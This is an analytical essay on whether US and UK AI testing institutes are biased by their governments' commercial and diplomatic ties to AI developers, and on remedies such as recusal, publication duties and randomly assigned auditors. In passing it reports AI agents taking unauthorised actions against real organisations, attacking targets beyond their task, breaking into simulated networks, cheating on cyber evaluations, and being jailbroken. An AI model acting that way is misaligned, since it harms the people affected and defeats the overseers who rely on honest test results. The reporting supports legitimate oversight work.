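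Members of both parties now treat the reports partly as a way to compete with China. Budd, who asked the White House in June to let publication continue, praised the institute for showing publicly how Chinese models compare with American ones and for helping businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms". Supporters who value the reports for this reason would be less enthusiastic about an equally detailed series on the weaknesses of American models.

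### What Britain has published about its partners

The UK institute has published many unwelcome findings about companies that have memoranda with Britain. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had taken over a simulated corporate network in three of ten attempts. In September The Next Web reported that, in the institute's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had attacked simulated targets outside the limits of its task.

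The institute's August 2026 disclosure of unauthorised actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents was more embarrassing. The agents had acted against real people and organisations, and the institute changed its procedures afterwards, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). The institute could hardly have published this to please either company, and the incident also reflected badly on its own precautions.

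London-based Google DeepMind, which has agreements with both the government and UK AISI, is a possible exception. The Star reported in May 2026 that the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, including Gemini. But the institute does not appear to have published a report on any Gemini model as detailed as those on Claude and OpenAI's models. Its list of announcements up to February 2026 includes evaluations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, but the only one listed for Google DeepMind is the new partnership. The institute may have included Gemini in broader publications, such as its Frontier AI Trends Report.

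The UK institute has published results for at least five named American models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1, Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Astra. None is from Google DeepMind, but this is weak evidence of favouritism because there are so few reports. If each report had been equally likely to concern Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, there would be a 13% chance, or (2/3)⁵, that none of the five concerned Google DeepMind. The institute also does not choose models at random. It reported on Mythos because the model's hacking skills alarmed people, and the Gemini models of the time may have been less alarming.

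Gemini 4 Argon, which the institute was testing in October 2026, should provide better evidence. If the model is as capable at hacking as its rivals but the institute publishes much less about it, suspicion of favouritism would be more reasonable.

### What could hide or imitate bias

Most of the evidence is unpublished. By May 2026 the US institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, but it had published only about five reports on particular models, two of them on American models. The unpublished evaluations could contain severe findings about American developers, or none. Outsiders cannot tell from the published reports whether the institute tests American models leniently or is only discreet about the results.

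Real differences between models can also look like bias. A fair tester would report worse safeguards for Chinese models if their developers had put less effort into them, and there is some sign that they have. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models from nine Chinese companies and found published safety results for only 31, nine of them at or before launch. The companies may have done more tests in private, and the review gave no comparable figure for American developers. Still, the 94% jailbreaking rate for DeepSeek could be an accurate measure of a model whose developers had neglected safeguards.

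Hacking scores are the hardest results to interpret, because a high score is both a warning to the public and good publicity for the model. The US institute's DeepSeek release lists weaker performance on cyber tasks among the ways DeepSeek "lags behind" American models, although a model that is worse at hacking is less dangerous if a criminal uses it.

The detailed findings about Mythos and Astra therefore show that the UK institute is willing to alarm the public, but they are weaker evidence that it is willing to hurt the companies' sales. The August disclosure is better evidence of the latter, because few customers want an agent that ignores its instructions.

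### How a study could detect bias

The best test would have two institutes with different ties examine the same models. Suppose that each score combines the model's true level, the institute's general strictness, chance, and a bias, b, that appears only when the institute's government has a tie to the developer. The US institute and a neutral laboratory then each test the same American and Chinese models. The bias is:

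b = (US institute's score for the American model − its score for the Chinese model) − (neutral laboratory's score for the American model − its score for the Chinese model)

The true difference between the models appears in both brackets and cancels out. Each laboratory's general strictness also cancels out, because it affects both of that laboratory's scores equally.

The DeepSeek figures show how this would work. The US institute found that jailbreaking succeeded 8% of the time against the American models and 94% against DeepSeek's, a gap of 86 percentage points. If a neutral laboratory repeated the tests and found 12% and 90%, a gap of 78 points, the US institute's results would favour the American models by eight points, and the remaining 78 would reflect real differences between the models.

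The neutral laboratory must have no similar tie. Britain would be a poor choice because it has memoranda with the leading American developers. If both institutes were equally lenient towards OpenAI, b would appear in both brackets and cancel out, however large it was.

The study would also need many more attempts than the institutes usually make. If success rates are near one half, each laboratory would need roughly 780 independent attempts on each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-percentage-point bias, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. That is practical for automated jailbreaking, but not for a simulated network attack that can use 100 million tokens per attempt. Mythos's three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

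Both laboratories would have to agree on their plan before they saw any results. It should specify the exact version of each model, the harness, the number of attempts, the token budget and how to combine scores. Each developer could also recommend a harness, so that testers could report results with both that one and the standard one. Graders should not know which model wrote each answer. For political content, the plan should include questions sensitive to each government and questions on neutral subjects where no difference is expected.

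A fixed plan would reveal bias in publication only if the laboratories also promised to publish every result by a set date. They could keep a public register that records each test when it begins, even if details stay confidential. Outsiders could then compare how often results on home and foreign developers went unpublished. Medical researchers register clinical trials for much the same reason.

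### How close has anyone come?

No published study appears to have followed such a design. The US institute adopted one part of it when it fixed its tests before evaluating DeepSeek V4 Pro. The UK institute took part in an international exercise on testing AI agents in July 2025, but said the aim was to improve testing methods, not to find out whether the testers were biased.

The joint report on Kimi K3 is further from the ideal than it looks. The UK and US institutes gave the model ten attempts at the same simulated network that Mythos had attacked. It completed all 32 steps in one of them and reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%.

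The report presents one set of results for both institutes, so readers cannot tell whether the British and American testers would have reached different answers separately. It also calls the findings preliminary and estimates the model's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone. Because both governments have ties to American developers and neither has a known tie to Moonshot, Kimi's maker, even separate scores would not have revealed a bias the institutes shared.

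GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench in the joint report, but 21.4% in the US institute's own report, published six days earlier. The gap hints at the size of ordinary error. A bias study would have to treat differences of two or three points as noise unless the laboratories had matched their set-ups exactly.

For now, private indices are the closest thing to a neutral comparison. The institute estimated that V4 Pro was eight months behind, compared with three to seven months on Epoch's index. The difference is in the direction one would expect if the institute favoured American models. But two months later it estimated that GLM-5.2 was about six months behind, which is within Epoch's range. If the institute's measurements were biased, the bias was small and did not last.

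## What would separate testing from buying, owning and promoting?

Outsiders cannot check most of the institutes' results, so a state that relies on those results has to judge them partly by the rules the testers work under. Governments could tighten those rules in several ways, from listing their ties to AI firms to letting someone else arrange the tests. The table starts with the weakest option.

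| Remedy | Effect on the ties | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Public register of ties | Makes contracts, memoranda, shares and export support visible | Every incentive to be lenient or harsh |
| Recusal and information barriers | Keep buyers, negotiators and trade officials away from test reports | The minister in charge of both sides |
| Fixed duty to publish | Stops officials with any of these interests from holding back a report | Weak testing; a skewed choice of models |
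| Secure term for the director | Makes it harder for a buyer, owner or promoter to punish a finding | Pressure through the budget |
| Statutory institute outside the promoting department | Ends the exporter's direct authority over testers | Purchases and shareholdings elsewhere in government |
| Neutral body that pays for and assigns tests | Weakens all four ties, if the body is independent of the government | Developers' control of access to models |

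### Registers and recusal

A register would list every contract, memorandum, subsidy, shareholding and export deal between a government and each developer whose models it tests. It would have to give the money committed as well as the advertised ceiling, because the two differed by a factor of 100 for OpenAI's Pentagon award. It should also name the official responsible for each tie, so that a foreign reader can see whether that person has authority over the institute. Much of the unclassified information is already public somewhere, so a register would cost little.

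Disclosure can backfire, though. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, had volunteers estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the volunteers guessed too high. When these advisers had to disclose their interest, they inflated their advice further, and the volunteers did not discount it enough. A finance ministry that learned of a large contract would likewise not know how far to adjust a test score.

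Recusal does more because it keeps people with an interest away from the result. Officials who negotiate with a developer would not see or comment on draft reports about its models, and the institute would record who in government did see or comment on them. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, the US offshore regulator told its inspectors to stay away from companies that employed their relatives or close friends, and from their own former employers for two years. The same rule would suit institutes that recruit from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But the US institute would struggle to follow it, because it is so small that it may have only one expert on a subject.

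Recusal cannot deal with the interests of a whole department. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with the family of Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, influenced his decisions on chip exports. Nobody has established that they did. Even if Lutnick left such decisions to a deputy, the deputy would still work for a department whose job includes selling American AI.

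### Publication and the director's job

The history of nuclear power shows that a government can hide an important result without altering it. In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated the industry, published an estimate that a severe reactor accident could kill up to 3,400 people. Its experts updated the study in 1964–65 for the larger reactors then planned and estimated up to 45,000 deaths. The commission kept the update from the public until 1973, when it released the papers under threat of a lawsuit.

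A duty to publish would make it much harder to delay test results. An institute might, for example, have to release a summary within 60 days of finishing a test. A named security official could remove dangerous details, but the summary would have to include a note that something was missing and the general reason. The Pentagon's weapons-testing office already has a similar duty to Congress. The duty would work whether the person who wanted a delay was a buyer, a shareholder or a trade official.

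Requiring the institutes to publish every result would not make a superficial test thorough, and it could reduce the number of tests. Developers benefit mainly from what the institutes tell them in private, so some might stop giving the institutes access to their models. Congress or Parliament could prevent that by also requiring developers to provide access.

Collin Burns's departure from the US institute after four days suggests that the director also needs some protection. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a House bill that would establish the institute in law, offers little. The House Science Committee's text (2026) would require the commerce secretary to appoint a qualified director within three months, but the clause on the director sets no fixed term and no limit on dismissal.

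Congress may have little freedom to protect an institute's director from dismissal. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not shield the single head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from dismissal by the president. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that the court's later decision in *Slaughter*, a case about the dismissal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission, puts new constraints on agencies' independence. A director who only tests models and publishes results might still qualify for protection, because the job involves little power over anyone. That argument would be weaker if Congress let the institute compel access or block a release. Even without legal protection, a fixed term would make an early dismissal conspicuous.

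Britain has no such obstacle. The head of its National Audit Office serves a single ten-year term, and the monarch can remove that person only at the request of both Houses of Parliament. Parliament could give the UK institute's director similar protection.

### What happened when Congress split the nuclear regulator

The breakup of the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) is the closest precedent for taking an institute out of the department that promotes its industry. A 1954 law required the AEC both to encourage private nuclear power and to protect the public from its dangers. By the early 1970s, some of the commission's own scientists doubted that the emergency cooling systems in reactors it had licensed would work, and critics argued that an agency committed to the industry's growth could not judge those systems fairly.

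Congress abolished the AEC in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. From January 1975 a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed and inspected reactors, while a separate agency, later absorbed into the Energy Department, took over research and weapons. The NRC had no duty to promote nuclear power, so a regulator who delayed a reactor was no longer holding up their own agency's programme. Its five members served staggered five-year terms, and no more than three could belong to one party.

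The people and their habits changed much less. Most of the NRC's staff came from the AEC's regulatory division. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, a presidential commission found that the old promotional attitude had survived the split and that the NRC had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. Many later improvements, such as better training for reactor operators and stricter emergency planning, were responses to the accident rather than the reorganisation.

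The split did not entirely solve the problem. In late 2001, 27 years later, NRC staff drafted an order to shut down the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio for an inspection, but then let the plant run until February 2002. Workers found that acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The NRC's inspector general concluded that a wish to limit the owner's costs had influenced the delay. An AI institute outside the Commerce Department could make the same kind of mistake, especially while it depended on developers for access and its staff moved to and from those companies.

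### The offshore-oil regulator

The Minerals Management Service, part of the US Interior Department, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's revenue from them and regulated the safety of their rigs. Leases and royalties brought in an average of about $13 billion a year, so the agency's revenue and safety jobs conflicted whenever a safety rule slowed drilling. A government that owns shares in an AI developer it tests has a similar conflict, because its treasury also gains when the company succeeds.

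On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 people and began the largest offshore oil spill in American history. Within a month the interior secretary ordered the break-up of the Minerals Management Service (MMS). By October 2011 three bodies had replaced it, one each for leasing, safety and revenue. Revenue staff and safety inspectors no longer worked for the same agency, and the revenue office reported to a different assistant secretary. The government also hired more inspectors, wrote stricter drilling rules and required companies to have systems for managing safety.

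The separation was only partial, because the leasing and safety bureaus still reported to the same assistant secretary. It also did little to improve the safety bureau's work. GAO found in 2016 that the bureau's restructuring had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its oversight, and that the bureau was still using investigation procedures from before the spill. In 2019 the Interior Department relaxed some of the drilling rules it had introduced after the disaster.

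The effect of the split is hard to isolate in either case, because each industry also changed its practices after an accident and nobody can observe what the old agency would have done. The splits probably removed a reason for leniency, which is useful even though other reasons remained. The MMS case suggests that a government gains less by moving a tester to another office under the same boss.

### What Congress and Britain are considering

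Most of the American proposals would keep the institute under that boss. The AI Security and Innovation Act would leave it in NIST and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, proposed an amendment raising the authorised budget from $20 million a year to $100 million, then withdrew it. Congress would still decide each year how much of the authorised budget the institute received.

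Establishing the institute in law would make it harder for a hostile administration to close, but could also give it a promotional purpose in law. The official record of U.S. Congress' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) states that the bill aims to "ensure continued United States leadership" in developing and evaluating AI. According to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, supported such a law in January because good standards would "empower the proliferation of this technology". A tester with that mission would not have to be lenient, but its staff might well feel that an adverse finding worked against the mission. A Senate bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act, would also give the institute a legal basis and similarly combines testing with support for industry, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan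 Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*.

The draft Great American AI Act, which Obernolte released with the Democrat Lori Trahan in June, went further. It would have authorised $100 million a year for 2027–29, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. According to Transformer, it would also have moved the institute out of NIST, but kept it in the Commerce Department, and had it license private organisations to audit developers. Its backers later divided the draft into 11 bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none had reached the House floor by mid-September, when Obernolte hoped to combine them for a vote in December. Any bill not passed before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027 will have to start again.

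The draft's safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, which would require outside verification of the largest developers. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) reports that Trahan has since proposed changes that would create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department and let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. These powers could make American oversight much stronger, but they would also put a regulator and an export promoter in one department, much as the AEC combined regulation and promotion until 1974.

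Some lawmakers have discussed moving the institute to the Energy, War or State Department, and the AI Security and Innovation Act provides for a study of its location. But an early text from the House Science Committee describes what happens "if" the commerce secretary conducts the study, which suggests that he could decline. The text also limits the study to moves within the Commerce Department.

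The other departments all have ties too. The War Department (the Pentagon) buys from the developers, the Energy Department has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, and the Commerce Department consults the State Department on its export packages. The Energy Department has expertise in nuclear and national-security work, so a move there could improve the tests without making them more impartial. City Journal's *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026) disagrees with those who want a move, arguing that the institute has the right focus and mainly needs more capacity. More money would help make the tests thorough, but it would not stop a minister from delaying a report.

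A fully independent agency has fewer backers. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed has proposed one, and Crowell & Moring lists it among many ideas for the next Congress. Democrats will control both chambers, but the president can veto their bills, and recent Supreme Court decisions may limit how independent any new agency can be.

In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, promised a bill that would make developers' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn Britain's institute into an arm's-length body. Ministers fund such bodies and usually appoint their leaders, but do not direct their daily work. The government does not appear to have introduced the bill, and in July 2026 it moved the institute closer to the prime minister by placing it in the Cabinet Office.

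### Who chooses the auditor?

Changing who hires and pays the tester has stronger experimental support than any of these reorganisations. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required many polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit but let each plant choose and pay its auditor, so an auditor who reported high emissions could expect to lose the client.

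The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator on 473 plants for two years. They randomly chose 233 of the plants for a new system, which assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Soon after the audits, other technicians repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their figures matched these checks.

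Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate air pollution, when 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Audit firms that worked under both systems reported more honestly only in the new one, which suggests that incentives mattered more than the auditors' characters.

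The plants then reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest fall, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters. Because the researchers introduced the changes together, they could not tell how much of the reduction came from random assignment, central payment or rechecking. The regulator could also fine or close a plant, so managers had good reason to respond to accurate figures. An AI institute has no such power, so a developer might respond much less.

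The experiment dealt with a different conflict of interest from the one at the government institutes. The factories paid their auditors, whereas OpenAI does not pay the UK institute, and the Gujarat regulator had no reported plan to sell the factories' products abroad. The result is good evidence that neutral payment and rechecking can stop testers from pleasing the companies they test, but much weaker evidence about testers who might want to please their own government.

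The auditors promised under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence are closer to the old Gujarat system. Six companies signed the accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of protection: internal controls, an internal team to run them, an "independent external auditor", and an independent board committee to oversee the rest. The accord is voluntary, and its text says only that turning the steps into law may make sense "over time".

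On 3 December administration officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to aim for a first meeting of the board committee by the end of January. Each company would apparently choose its own auditor. The auditor's main task is to assess whether the company's controls work, not how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Under the published outline, the reports go to the board committee, and the outline states no duty to publish them.

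State laws may make such audits somewhat more reliable. California has created a process for validating AI auditors, and Illinois will require annual independent audits of developers' safeguards from 2028. Validation can exclude incompetent auditors, but it does less to prevent competent auditors from being lenient with clients they want to keep.

In a policy memo, the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, proposes a federal clearinghouse that follows the Gujarat design more closely. It would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers who opted in, and assign an auditor to each job. The proposal is not yet a bill. Developers could avoid an unwelcome auditor by staying out, though customers or insurers might eventually expect them to join.

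The clearinghouse would separate the auditor from the developer, but its direct government oversight would still pose a problem for a relying state. If the overseeing government held shares in OpenAI or promoted its exports, officials might influence which auditors got accreditation or which tests counted. An international body, or a clearinghouse with several governments on its board, would be further from any one country's industry but would find it harder to get secret information.

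### What independence could cost

Testing for some dangers requires information that governments keep secret. To judge whether a model gives useful advice on nuclear or biological weapons, a tester has to know which steps are difficult, and part of that knowledge is classified. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, argues in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* that outside organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. His American AI Security Act, introduced in November, would make developers submit their most powerful models to the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, usually for 30 days before release.

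The bill would give the government firm access and expert testers. Foreign governments would probably learn little, since an intelligence agency has many reasons to keep its findings secret. The bill would therefore solve an American problem but not the relying state's.

Access can also depend on political help. In October, a minister's lobbying helped the UK institute regain access to American models. An independent laboratory would have had nobody of that rank to argue for it. A tester with weaker ties to the White House might find it even harder to be heard than the US institute did with Mythos and Fable.

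These drawbacks come largely from an institute leaving government without legal powers. A national auditor can be independent of ministers and still have a right to see their papers, and the Pentagon's test office handles secret weapons data while reporting to Congress. A law could likewise give an independent AI institute security-cleared staff and a right to test models. Recruitment would still be difficult. Kratsios told a House hearing in July that the experts the US institute needs could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

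A cheaper option is to leave the institutes where they are and add rechecks like those used in Gujarat. An outside laboratory with no ties to the developer or the institute's government would repeat a random tenth of the tests and publish any large differences. The institute's staff would not know in advance which results it would check. The laboratory could start with automated jailbreaking, which needs little classified knowledge. Developers would have to give a second tester access to their unreleased models, which for now they are free to refuse.

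## How much should a relying state trust a result from a tied evaluator?

Neither institute has a legal duty to publish or is subject to random rechecks, so for now a relying state has to use results from governments with ties to the developers. Such a tie can make the absence of a warning nearly worthless but leave a published warning almost as informative as it would be without the tie.

### A worked example

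The figures in this example are invented, because nobody knows the real ones. An institute tests 1,000 models, of which 200 (20%) are dangerous. Its test flags 90% of the dangerous models and 5% of the safe ones. It therefore flags 180 dangerous models and 40 safe ones, and clears 20 dangerous models and 760 safe ones.

In the first case, the institute publishes every adverse finding and nothing about the models it clears. A foreign ministry that hears nothing about a model then knows that the model is one of the 780 that passed, 20 of which are dangerous. The chance that this model is dangerous has fallen from 20% to 20/780, or about 2.6%.

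If officials withhold half of the adverse findings, 90 dangerous models and 20 safe ones join the 780 that the ministry hears nothing about. Of these 890 models, 110 are dangerous, or about 12.4%. If officials withhold every adverse finding, the ministry hears nothing about any of the 1,000 models, and the dangerous share is 20%, the same as before testing.

| Adverse findings withheld | Models with no published finding | Dangerous models among them | Chance of danger after silence | Chance of danger after a published adverse finding |
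|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 780 | 20 | 2.6% | 82% |
| Half | 890 | 110 | 12.4% | 82% |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | No findings published |

If officials withhold a share w of adverse findings, the chance that a model is dangerous when they report none is (0.02 + 0.18w) / (0.78 + 0.22w). A ministry that refuses any model with more than a 10% chance of being dangerous could rely on their silence only if they withheld less than about 37% of adverse findings, and it would rarely know whether they did.

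A published adverse finding is just as likely to be correct if the evaluator withholds some of the others. If it withholds none, 180 of the 220 adverse findings are correct, or about 82%. If it withholds half, 90 of the 110 it publishes are correct, the same proportion.

This holds only if officials withhold correct findings and false alarms at the same rate. If they classify the most serious findings, they may withhold correct ones more often than false ones. Withholding three-quarters of the correct findings and a quarter of the false ones would leave 45 correct and 30 false, and the share that is correct would drop to 60%. But an institute that expects a powerful developer to object may recheck its work and discard most of its mistakes before publishing. If it published 90 correct findings and only 10 false ones, the share would be 90%. Extra checking seems the more likely effect when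 an institute criticises a partner, because a mistake would be embarrassing.

Weak testing also makes silence less reassuring. If the testers stopped early and caught only 45% of the dangerous models, they would miss 110, and a model with no public warning would have a 12.6% chance (110/870) of being dangerous. The chance would be almost the same if they had tested properly and officials had hidden half of the results.

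A tied institute may test a rival's model too harshly. If bias raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to 30%, the institute flags 240 safe models along with the 180 dangerous ones, so a flagged model has a 43% chance of being dangerous (180/420). The ministry should be more worried than it was before the test, but the model is still more likely to be safe than dangerous.

A second test by a neutral laboratory with the original error rates would help a great deal. The chance would rise to 93% if that laboratory also flagged the model and fall to 7% if it cleared it. Both figures assume that the two laboratories make unrelated mistakes, which they might not if they used the same flawed benchmark.

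The share of models assumed to be dangerous matters too. If it were only 5%, even an unbiased institute's adverse findings would be right only about 49% of the time. The example also assumes that each model is either dangerous or not, and that the institute tests every model.

### When silence is damning

Economists have a more optimistic theory of silence. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) analyses a salesman who can conceal facts about his product but cannot lie about them. A sensible buyer assumes that anything concealed is bad, so a salesman with an excellent product discloses the facts. Buyers then assume that a salesman who stays silent has a less than excellent product, so a salesman with a good product discloses too, and the same reasoning continues down to the worst product. Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism" and finds that it leads to full disclosure.

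If this applied to AI testing, a government would gain little by hiding a bad result, because everyone would assume the worst. But Milgrom's buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back, and can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He left open what happens when the buyer can't tell. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* examines a seller whose tests are occasionally inconclusive. A seller with a bad result can then keep quiet and pass for one whose test was inconclusive. Buyers no longer treat silence as proof of low quality, and some information always stays hidden.

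Using the same invented figures, suppose an institute publishes its clean results and withholds every adverse one. If the ministry knows that the institute has tested a model but sees no result, the finding must have been adverse, and the chance that the model is dangerous is 82%. If there is only a 50% chance that a test took place, the model may simply be untested. Of 1,000 such models, 500 are untested, 100 of them dangerous, and 110 have withheld adverse findings, 90 of them correct. So 190 of the 610 models without a published result are dangerous, or 31%. If the institute tests only one model in ten, the figure is 21%, close to the 20% of all models that are dangerous.

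An institute's silence is a bad sign only when the audience knows that a test took place and would expect to hear about a good result. If the institute says nothing, the chance of danger is 2.6% when it publishes all its warnings and nothing else, and 82% when it publishes only good news.

Google's Gemini 4 Argon shows how hard this is to apply. Foreign governments have known since October 2026 that the UK institute was testing the model, but by late November AISI had listed no report on it among its publications. The testers may still have been working, found little worth reporting, or shared their findings only with Google. The institute has promised no publication date, so the lack of a report is not yet a reason for suspicion.

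Milgrom also considered a buyer who can absorb only a few facts. The salesman picks the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst of those he mentioned. A ministry can read a short summary of test results in the same way. The US institute's summary of its report on the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking, for instance, omitted the mathematics test on which Kimi beat every American model in the comparison.

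### When the wording cannot be checked

Testers also make judgements that outsiders cannot verify, such as whether a risk is "moderate". *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) found that an informed speaker whose interests differ from the listener's ends up reporting only a broad category, not the precise facts. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the speaker can reveal everything if the two sides want the same thing, but the listener learns nothing if their interests are directly opposed.

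In another invented example, which falls in between, a model's danger is equally likely to be at any level from 0 to 100. A ministry wants precautions that match the danger. The institute knows the true level but wants the precautions set 10 points lower, perhaps to protect an export deal. The ministry would not believe an exact number from the institute, because it knows the institute would understate the danger.

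The institute can still credibly use two words, "low" for anything below 70 and "high" for anything above. The ministry sets its precautions at the middle of the reported range, 35 for "low" and 85 for "high". At a true level of 70, the institute wants precautions of 60, which is equally far from both. It prefers to report "low" below that level and "high" above it, so it has no reason to lie. If the institute wanted precautions 25 or more points below the true level, the range for "high" would shrink to nothing and the ministry could learn nothing from its reports.

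When a tester is lenient, its harsh ratings are more informative than its mild ones. This institute could rate a model with a danger level of 65 as "low", so a "high" rating from it is a serious warning.

Published evaluations fall between the two theories. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats the theories as ends of a continuum, with facts that a speaker can hide but not falsify at one end and claims that nobody can check at the other. A score published with the number of attempts and the computing budget is close to the first end. The US institute's description of Kimi K2 Thinking as "only a modest improvement" is closer to the second. A ministry should give more weight to scores than to descriptions like this one.

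### A rule for reading results

These examples support treating a tied evaluator's adverse finding against its own side as strong evidence, its silence as weak evidence, and its criticism of a rival as a claim that needs checking. By the same logic, a ministry can usually believe praise for a rival, such as the US institute's finding that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than an American model on most tests.

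Some checks on criticism of Chinese models already exist. AISI found that V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 performed on hacking tests like leading closed models released four to seven months before them. This is a partial check on the US institute's estimate of an eight-month lag for V4 Pro, because that estimate also covered subjects other than hacking.

To apply the rule, a ministry has to know whose side a developer is on at the time of the test. For Anthropic, that changed within months in 2026.

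Firms may also sometimes welcome an adverse finding, because it can show how powerful their model is. After Anthropic and OpenAI admitted in summer 2026 that their models had caused cybersecurity incidents, some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt for this purpose, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. There is no evidence that they were, and attacking real organisations would be an unlikely way to attract customers. The suspicion is more reasonable for high hacking scores, so the rule works best for findings that nobody would want to advertise, such as broken safeguards.

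### Questions for the evaluator's government

A relying state can ask five questions before it decides how much weight to give a result.

1. **What does your government buy from this developer, own in it or promote for it?** The answer shows which side the developer is on. The ministry should ask the same about the developer's main competitors, since a government with no tie to a Chinese company may be promoting that company's American rivals.
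2. **Who can stop publication?** The best answer names an official and the permitted grounds. The ministry should also ask how many finished adverse reports officials held back in the past year. Even a rough number would give it an estimate of w.
3. **Did the developer review the text?** A list of the changes made after any review would show whether the developer influenced the conclusions.
4. **Can we inspect the methods and transcripts?** A transcript records what a model did during a test. It matters because AISI has found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, which a bare score would not reveal.
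5. **Is the version you tested the one on sale?** Testers often switch off safeguards to measure what a model can do. The result then describes what could happen if someone stole the model or got past its safeguards, and an ordinary customer may face less risk.

The US government is likely to find the question about methods difficult to answer. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for information and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. An ally might get a confidential briefing, but most relying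 states could probably expect no more than the American public received.

If a government refuses to answer, the ministry can apply Milgrom's skepticism and assume that the answer is unflattering. An outsider may not know whether an institute has tested a model, but the government certainly knows what it buys and who can stop a report. Secrecy may justify withholding transcripts of a biological-weapons test, but it is a poor reason for refusing to disclose whether the developer edited the report.

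### Two results put to the test

On 1 December 2026 the UK institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy, a well-defended simulated company network, in every completed run. The American example is the July report on Kimi K3, which the two institutes produced together and NIST published.

| Question | UK: Zero Energy | US: Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | Memorandum with OpenAI; ChatGPT in government offices | No known tie to its maker, Moonshot; promotes American rivals |
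| Who can stop publication? | No published rule | White House officials reportedly ordered a halt in June, but this report appeared |
| Developer review | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Methods | Technical report with many stated limits | Public hacking benchmark; earlier reports explain the scoring |
| Version on sale? | No: pre-release version with safeguards off | Kimi's safeguards were on; those of the American models were off |

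The Zero Energy result is strong evidence of what the models can do, partly because the institute admitted its own mistakes. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that an error in the network's set-up gave the models a better starting position than the testers intended. But the rule about unwelcome findings applies less strongly here, because the institute was not contradicting its partner. OpenAI had already concluded that Astra met the company's own "critical" threshold for hacking ability.

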